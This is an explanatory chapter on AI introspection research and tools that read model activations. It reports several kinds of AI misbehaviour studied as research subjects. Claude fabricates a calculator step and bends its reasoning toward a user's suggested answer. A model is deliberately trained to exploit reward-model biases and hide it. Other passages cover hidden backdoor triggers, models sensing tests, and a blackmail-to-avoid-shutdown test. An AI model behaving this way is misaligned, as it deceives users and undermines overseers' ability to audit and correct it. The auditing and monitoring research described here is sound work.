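Writing out the steps before answering could make a model's account of its reasoning more accurate, because the model reads those steps back in and can use them. Anthropic's researchers traced three cases of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model worked out the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, as its written steps suggested. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out without help. In one of these, it wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none. The trace showed no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.

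In the remaining case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 ÷ 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (The cosine is actually about 0.76.) When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude changed its written steps to lead to that answer. It always worked out the square root correctly, whichever answer they suggested.

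Someone reading only the text would see three ordinary calculations. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate different possibilities, so the cases show that written steps can be misleading, but not how often they are.

### Training a model to explain its computations

If a model's explanations are wrong because nothing in training connects them to its computation, researchers can try training it to explain that computation accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) models on tens of thousands of example explanations, using existing interpretability tools to determine the correct answers. Each explanation described what information a feature encodes, how the model's activations affect one another, or how much particular words in the input influenced the output.

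The fine-tuned models could also explain cases they had not been trained on. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own workings that other models lack.

This access may be fairly modest. A model already uses activations in its own format, while another model has to learn what they mean, so the advantage need not come from the model observing its own thinking. The interpretability tools can also be wrong, in which case the model learns their mistakes. None of the three tasks requires the model to explain a whole procedure, such as the two paths in the addition example. According to MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability*, this training could also make models more predictable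 by pushing them to behave in ways that fit a concise explanation, but the research is at an early stage.

Training can therefore improve some explanations of computations, at least where a tool already supplies the right answer. Without such training, a model's account of its own steps is the least trustworthy kind of self-explanation, because a textbook method can give the same answer as the method the model used.

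### Describing a habit nobody mentioned

Models have done better at describing how they tend to behave. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions in which the answer was always the riskier option. The training examples never described this pattern, but the models reported a preference for risk when later asked about themselves. Models that had learned to write insecure code said their code was insecure. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, list this work among the evidence that models can introspect without special training.

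Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) asked for something more exact. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats, loans or holidays, using randomly generated weights for the attributes. If an option scores *x*₁ on one attribute, *x*₂ on the next and so on, its value is

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Suppose that natural light has a weight of 3 and quiet a weight of 1. A flat that scores 5 for light and 2 for quiet has a value of 17, so the model should prefer it to one that scores 3 and 7, which has a value of 16. In training, the models saw the options and the right choices, but not the weights. When the researchers asked how much each attribute mattered, the models' answers largely matched the weights behind their choices. Training the models to report weights made their reports more accurate, even for decisions where training had not given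 them particular weights.

The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense about what people want in a flat. These reports are therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than an explanation that merely sounds right.

However, the models may not have observed themselves choosing. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Bozoukov and colleagues (2025), who found that a single direction in a model's activations could capture self-descriptions like those in Betley's study. Perhaps training strengthens something like the character of a risk-taker, which makes both risky choices and bold self-descriptions more likely. The description would then be accurate because it has the same cause as the behaviour. That is good enough for predicting what the model will do, but later training might teach the model to call itself cautious without making its choices more cautious.

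Betley and colleagues also trained models to have habits that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had such a habit, but they usually could not state the trigger. A user who asked might therefore learn that something was wrong without learning when to expect it.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider would?

Researchers have also compared models with outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. In 2025, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on examples of that behaviour.

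In one of these tests, the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second character. They then trained it further to change how it answered, without training it to predict the new answers. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. It was therefore doing more than repeating facts it had learned about itself earlier, although most of its predictions were wrong.

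Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that introspection must give more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set a lower standard. They too reject a model's account of how it did creative writing, but they accept some cases in which a model correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. A model might notice that its text is unusually wild and conclude that the temperature is high. Another model could reach the same conclusion from the same text, so this is not introspection under Song and colleagues' definition.

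Models' reports of what they know have a similar weakness. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' true accuracy. In other subjects, they followed how consistently the model chose the same option. In those subjects, a model that would choose the same wrong answer 95 times out of 100 would therefore report high confidence when a warning would be most useful.

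Leading models are also poor at judging their general abilities. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick tests in which models could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 predicted similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and recent models generally underestimated their scores. Their estimates barely changed when they could search the web and write code to test themselves. Variengien suspects that the models rely more on what people wrote about earlier models than on evidence from their own behaviour.

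A model's report about itself is therefore fairly good evidence of a specific habit it learned in training, but much weaker evidence of how capable or reliable it is. Researchers can check both kinds of report against the model's behaviour.

### Injecting a thought

Checking a model's report of its current internal contents is harder, because researchers first have to know what those contents are. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes how Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this problem in 2025 by inserting known content into the model.

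In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used the same method that the J-space study used for its concepts to find a direction for each of 50 words. Adding one of these directions to a model's activations steers the model. Lindsey then told a model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

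Researchers ask whether the model detects anything because an injection of "bread" makes it more likely to write the word "bread". If asked what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "bread" only because the injection made that word more likely. There is no obvious reason the injection would also make it more likely to write "yes". And if the model says that it has noticed something before it mentions bread, it cannot have worked this out by reading its own answer.

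Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to notice one. The injections didn't make Claude more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. The rate was still 18% when the instructions let Claude talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to have noticed an injection.

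Claude did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Claude said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised an injected concept.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must not go through the model's own written output. The model must also have registered that it is in that state, rather than just turning an impulse to say "bread" into the word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. That criterion matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model is representing, because a direct translation of the content into words would be enough.

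Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He forced Claude to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected "bread" into the activations from before the forced response, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the word after the response did not have the same effect. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant a word, but its explanation of why can still be a confabulation.

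### Do models notice more than they report?

Some researchers think these experiments underestimate models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

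The informative prompt also made the model better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, raising the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information. If the nine were equally common, perfect identification would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take the improvement as evidence against generic noise as the explanation. Lederman and Mahowald object that steering makes the model more likely to mention the injected concept whether or not it recognises it, and that the experiment does not clearly separate this effect from recognition.

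Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suspected that training a chatbot to refuse certain requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. They changed the model instead of the prompt, removing the direction associated with refusal from the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. It then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, and both detected and correctly named 24.1%, up from 4.6%. The false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

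How reliable such a detector is depends on how often injections occur. If half of all cases involve an injection, as in the experiment, about 90% of the yes-answers are correct. If only one case in a hundred does, about 8% are correct, because false alarms from cases without an injection far outnumber the true detections.

Macar and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They found features that respond to injections and suppress later features that normally make the model answer "no". The version of Gemma trained only to predict text lacked this mechanism and claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

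Training can make models much better at detecting and naming concepts injected into them, but the skill may be narrow. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone improved naming little, and neither kind of training much improved performance on related tasks, such as controlling which concepts the model represents.

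### Guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When they injected concepts at the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials with coherent answers, and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

The models were much worse at naming the concept the researchers had injected. Qwen succeeded at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen guessed wrong, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, unrelated to the injected concept.

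In a further test, Lederman and Mahowald made the model reply to the instructions with the injected word, such as "Bread", in place of the usual "Ok". This put the answer in the text where the model could see it. Naming improved more than detection at every layer. In another test, they stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, and it then came up with the right concept far less often. They conclude that the models detect *that* something is unusual and then guess what it is. When a guess is right, the probable reason is that the continuing injection pushed the word into the answer. (They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.)

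### What does a "yes" mean?

Even the detection may be less impressive than it looks, because an injection might just make a model more likely to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with ordinary questions whose answer was clearly no. But when they used questions more like the original one, Qwen was as likely at many layers to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one setting without this problem, Qwen still answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains.

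Other studies found no convincing effect in open models. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injections raise the score for "yes" only on the question about injected thoughts or also on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models do not qualify as introspective. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports a null result under Lindsey's strict criterion, which requires a model to both notice and name the injection. Lederman and Mahowald had some success with the same model, so the result seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

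Macar and colleagues have a good argument against the simplest version of the yes-bias, in which detection is just a push along a single "yes" direction. If that version were right, then for any two concept directions A and B, at most one of the differences A − B and B − A could trigger detection, because they point in exactly opposite directions. But for concepts that Gemma was good at detecting, both differences triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. A single direction therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though the model could still have a general mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance.

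*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found evidence that models may detect tampering with their internal states only by noticing that something is unusual, much as a person can notice that a sentence is strange without examining their own mind. The models could not reliably distinguish this tampering from manipulation of the input. The paper also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did equally well, so the models could have succeeded without access to their internal states.

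Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviewed a year of injection experiments and repeated several of them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Only developers can run these experiments on the most plausible candidates for introspection, so Shiller leaves it to researchers at those companies to show that their models really are different.

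These doubts mostly concern whether a model can notice that something has happened inside it. They apply less to the finding that replacing a concept in Claude's J-space changes the concept it names when asked. A model's report of what it is thinking about can therefore be useful evidence, at least where researchers have tested that kind of report by changing the content of the model's thinking. Its added remarks are less trustworthy. When Lindsey injected a direction for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with shouting but also called the thought "overly intense", and the experiment could not show whether that description was true.

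## Can other tools put a model's inner states into words?

A language model can report only what reaches the processing that produces its answers. A second model may not have that limit, because researchers can train it to describe activations and then give it activations copied from the first. For example, the count that Claude uses to break lines doesn't show up in its J-space while it wraps text, but a second model might still be able to name the count if it is in the activation. Similarly, Biederman and Shiffrar stated a cue that chick sexers used but had never needed to describe.

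Probes read information from activations, but researchers have to choose what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. The Jacobian lens doesn't require them to choose, but it produces only a list of single words. Newer tools write whole sentences, but because they are language models themselves, they can write fluent sentences that have little to do with the activation.

### Answering questions about an activation

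Alexander Pan and colleagues built a training set called LatentQA from conversations in which an instruction determines part of the assistant's behaviour. In one, the user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next reply. The researchers record activations from the conversation and pair them with a question and its correct answer. For example, the question might be how the assistant engages the user, and the answer that it presents paradoxes. A reader model is trained to give the correct answer from the activations and the question, without seeing the conversation. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call such readers activation oracles, and found that they answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct text from activations.

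When such a reader answers correctly, the answer may come from the activations or from the reader's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a LatentQA reader made from Llama 3.1 8B on another copy of the same model. The reader averaged 64% across six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses. Llama got the same average when given only the original text and the question, so reading the activations did not improve the average.

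Li and colleagues then trained the target model, but not the reader, on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The reader answered none of the questions about these facts correctly. They also ran the reverse test, training the reader but not the target on such facts. When given the target's activations, the reader now answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been correct by chance. Still, the two results suggest that the reader mostly identified who the text was about and answered from its own training.

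These were small models, and a reader with broader training might do better. A separate problem is that questions hint at what the answer might be. Anthropic's researchers found that rewording a question shifted their readers' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, one reader gave a made-up explanation about users choosing memorable codes. An auditor who asks a reader whether a model represents its user as Russian may get a "yes" because the question suggested it.

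### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both the questions and the need for known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers *ĥ*, its attempt to rebuild the activation. The training signal is the squared distance between the two,

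error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The researchers train the reconstructor directly to reduce this error. They train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and the training makes those that lead to a smaller error more likely. The model under study stays unchanged.

To measure success, they compare the average error with that of always guessing the average activation:

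variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error of guessing the mean).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations have an average error of 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

The reconstruction error does not penalize unreadable descriptions. In some early runs, the verbalizer produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a model might be thinking about as it reads a given text. After this step alone, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close to the style of these summaries.

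The verbalizer's ordinary-looking sentences could still have contained a hidden code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the descriptions' meaning.

### What the descriptions brought to light

The NLA was most useful when researchers did not know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the user had mentioned anything that pointed to Russia. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. These examples are good evidence for the descriptions because they can be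 checked without the NLA.

The researchers also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never voiced suspicion, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

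These comparisons show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this difference need not be a belief about being tested. An activation that encoded only that a prompt looked artificial would give the same results.

For an auditing test, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had deliberately misaligned. It had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model was exploiting biases the model knew about. The auditor won 12% to 15% of the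 time with an NLA but no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even with other tools for reading activations.

An NLA therefore improved the auditor's chances at least fourfold, though the auditor still lost most of the time. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had its own memory of the Oxford documents, and it sometimes named the study even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?" It may have answered partly from memory, like the readers that Li and colleagues tested. This does less harm in an audit, because the memory came from the model under investigation, but the auditor still can't be sure that the model's activations represented reward models when it added the chocolate. An NLA for a later layer named particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation did affect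 what the verbalizer wrote.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

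Deleting a true claim from a description made reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one, which gave some reason to expect that training would reduce the errors. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and the writing got worse.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions either had no support in the original text or contradicted it. One description gave a stage performer three different "real" names, none of them correct. Yet a second model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of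 the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. (An unsupported claim about the text could still reflect something the model was expecting, so these figures do not measure how often the descriptions were wrong about the model.)

A description can be mostly false and still useful, because it only has to help the reconstructor find the right activation. If a passage concerns a Korean king, a description that names the wrong king from the same dynasty still moves the reconstruction in roughly the right direction. Šekrst and Geld take this further by imagining a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, the second half could be missing or false without lowering the score much. They conclude that reconstruction tests whether a description *identifies* a state, and that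 a description can do this without correctly explaining what the state does.

Their argument shows that the score cannot establish whether an explanation is correct. It does not show how often explanations are wrong, and the second half of a real description may well affect the score. The experiments with deleted claims don't establish whether explanations are correct either, because they covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and none about the model's thinking.

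Reconstruction can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor must still guess one direction. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. Without the description, the possible errors for the same guess are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description gets no reward.

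Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy looks about equally like "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now reduces the error. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. The basic problem remains, because a false claim can still earn a reward if it helps predict the activation.

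### Writing texts that produce the same state

Another way to convey what an activation represents is to give examples. Researchers have long searched large collections of text for passages that strongly activate a given direction, but a collection may not contain a good one. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write such passages. Their example writer starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. It receives a direction *v* and writes a text *x*. The researchers then run the original model on that text and compute

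score = the largest value of cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*)) over the tokens *t* of the text,

where *h*ₜ(*x*) is the activation at token *t*. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The example writer first learns from existing pairs of directions and texts, and then from reinforcement learning on this score.

Anyone with access to the model can therefore check an example by running the model on it. This check doesn't need a second model to judge the text, or a reconstructor, which could reward a false claim. Subtracting the average activation first makes the score stricter. With this stricter score, a single example for an unfamiliar activation scored 0.80 on average and the best of 64 scored 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best passage in a collection of 10 million tokens.

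The examples can reveal a step that the model did not write down. Qwen read an unfinished sentence about the state flag that shows a large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair". From the activation at the end, the example writer produced a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag. On 92 prompts with an unstated step, at least one of eight examples named the missing thing 50% of the time. Eight NLA descriptions, about four times as long, did so 82% of the time. The two methods were about equally good at revealing which concept a steering direction represented. A judge choosing from ten options picked the right concept 96% of the time with the examples and 93% with the NLA.

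Running the model confirms that a text produces a similar activation but doesn't show which part of the text matters, so someone still has to work out what the examples have in common, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with pictures of chicks. The examples may also be too alike. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of reusable directions. Descriptions based on generated examples picked out only 38% of the other passages that activated the direction, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real text.

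### Is the information there, or does the model use it?

An accurate description of an activation may not explain what the model did, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use for the task. When Claude continued a Spanish passage, for example, it held the label "Spanish" but didn't use it to write the continuation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls a claim faithful if it is true of the activation, and does not apply the term to claims about what the model computes afterward.

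Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether readers help people, or in this case an AI agent, predict what drives a model's behaviour. Gemma 3 27B had explained a piece of code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min.

For the inputs 10 and 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names "max" and "min" caused this mistake. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it occurred only once in 30 attempts.

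The researchers collected many such cases by editing prompts and measuring the effects. They gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools made the agent's predictions more accurate. They sometimes revealed helpful information, but at other times they missed it or misled the agent.

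The tools almost always mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but left out the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This is understandable, since an NLA describes one activation at one point, and its training does not reward describing what later layers do with that activation.

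To test whether Claude uses what an NLA describes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions and used the result to steer Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

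In another case, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adjusted the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it cannot have worked just by making a particular answer more likely. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that it is therefore a belief, since a record of the instructions could have the same effect. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

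The table sets out what researchers can conclude from each kind of test.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A reader answers correctly about an activation | The information is present, if the reader could not have guessed it or known it already |
| A description lets a reconstructor rebuild the activation | The description identifies the state |
| A generated text produces a similar activation | Text of this kind is enough to bring about the state |
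| Changing the activation changes the behaviour as predicted | The model uses the information at that point |
| Changing the prompt changes the behaviour | The behaviour depends on that part of the prompt, by whatever route |

### When a state has no short description

All these tools describe activations to people, so they may fail where a model's categories don't match human ones. For example, a model might sort loan applications by a property that combines dozens of small cues and has no name. If an auditor asked whether the model classed an applicant as risky, a tool that answers questions about activations might answer yes because "risky" is the closest familiar concept.

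An NLA would probably list some of the cues, quote parts of the application and mention a related concept, because each of these helps the reconstructor a little. The rest of the state would show up as reconstruction error. The 20% to 40% of the variance that Anthropic's NLAs did not explain might come from states like this, or just from details that didn't fit into a few hundred words. A code that only the reconstructor could read would be especially useful for conveying such a state, so the training that keeps descriptions in plain English may also keep them incomplete.

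The example writer has an advantage here, because it can write an instance of a category that nobody can define. It would produce applications that the model places in the category, and a person who studied enough of them might learn to recognise others. But in one test, it failed to activate 6.5% of the sparse autoencoder directions, even with 64 attempts at each. Directions related to lists and tables were much harder than those for topics, perhaps because they depend on where a word stands in a longer document. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a single direction does not contain enough information to recreate that context. If so, other tools that describe inner states in text should have trouble with it too.

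A tool's failure to describe a state does not show that the state cannot be put into words. In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen to produce certain words whenever it met a secret trigger. They gave the example writer the direction that detected the trigger, tried both that direction and its opposite, and kept the better result. The example writer named the trigger in 69% of its texts when the trigger was a topic such as Norway or dogs. It never did so when the trigger was a three-digit code, although a code such as "864" is easy to state.

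### Reading activations to monitor models in use

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and would prioritize research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that one reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who read only a model's text will miss more problems if the text reveals less of its thinking, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

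An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so using one to monitor every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The monitor has to sample tokens instead, and can miss what it is looking for. This happened in a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged from its 50 sampled tokens. Reading more tokens might not have been enough, because even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right beside Claude's stated suspicion did not mention it.

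## Can what a model cannot explain be learned from its behaviour?

The British laser builders and the Glasgow physicists learned much of what they needed from people whose experiments already worked. Chess coaches teach in a similar way, setting puzzles on one theme, such as sacrificing a piece, until the pupil finds such moves in new positions, even if neither of them could define the theme exactly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of the world's best players could learn this way from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing itself and plays better than any person.

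### Finding chess ideas that nobody had named

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through the positions those moves could lead to. The search leaves a record of the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and of weaker alternatives. Schut and colleagues assumed that some idea often lies behind the preference, and that a direction in the network's activations represents it. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation at move *t* of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation at the same point in a weaker one, they looked for a vector *v* with

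*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*.

Many vectors satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero and remove irrelevant detail. When a line of moves was meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They searched in positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the ideas behind those moves had probably appeared late in training.

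Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether each idea could be taught to another network. For each vector, they collected positions that fitted it, trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Before this training, the early version had agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of such positions. The network learned much more from positions that shared an idea than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

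To check for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from directions typical of AlphaZero's games and from the same number of directions typical of human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions always did better, which removed 27.1% of those left. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The second filter can show that an idea is rare in human games, but not that no player has ever thought of it.

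### What four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
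|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked a black pawn into advancing to h6 to attack it, and only then retreated to e3. By drawing the pawn forward, this seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. On this concept, one grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

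Together, the four players went from solving 25% of the puzzles correctly to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

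It is also unclear what the players learned. For the early version of AlphaZero, the study included a comparison with training on random positions, but it had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. The players may have learned only that the surprising move tends to be right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for surprising moves. However, the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Someone who has already seen the right move may only need more confidence in it. Testing players on concepts they had not studied would have helped to show whether they had learned the concepts or just to trust surprising moves.

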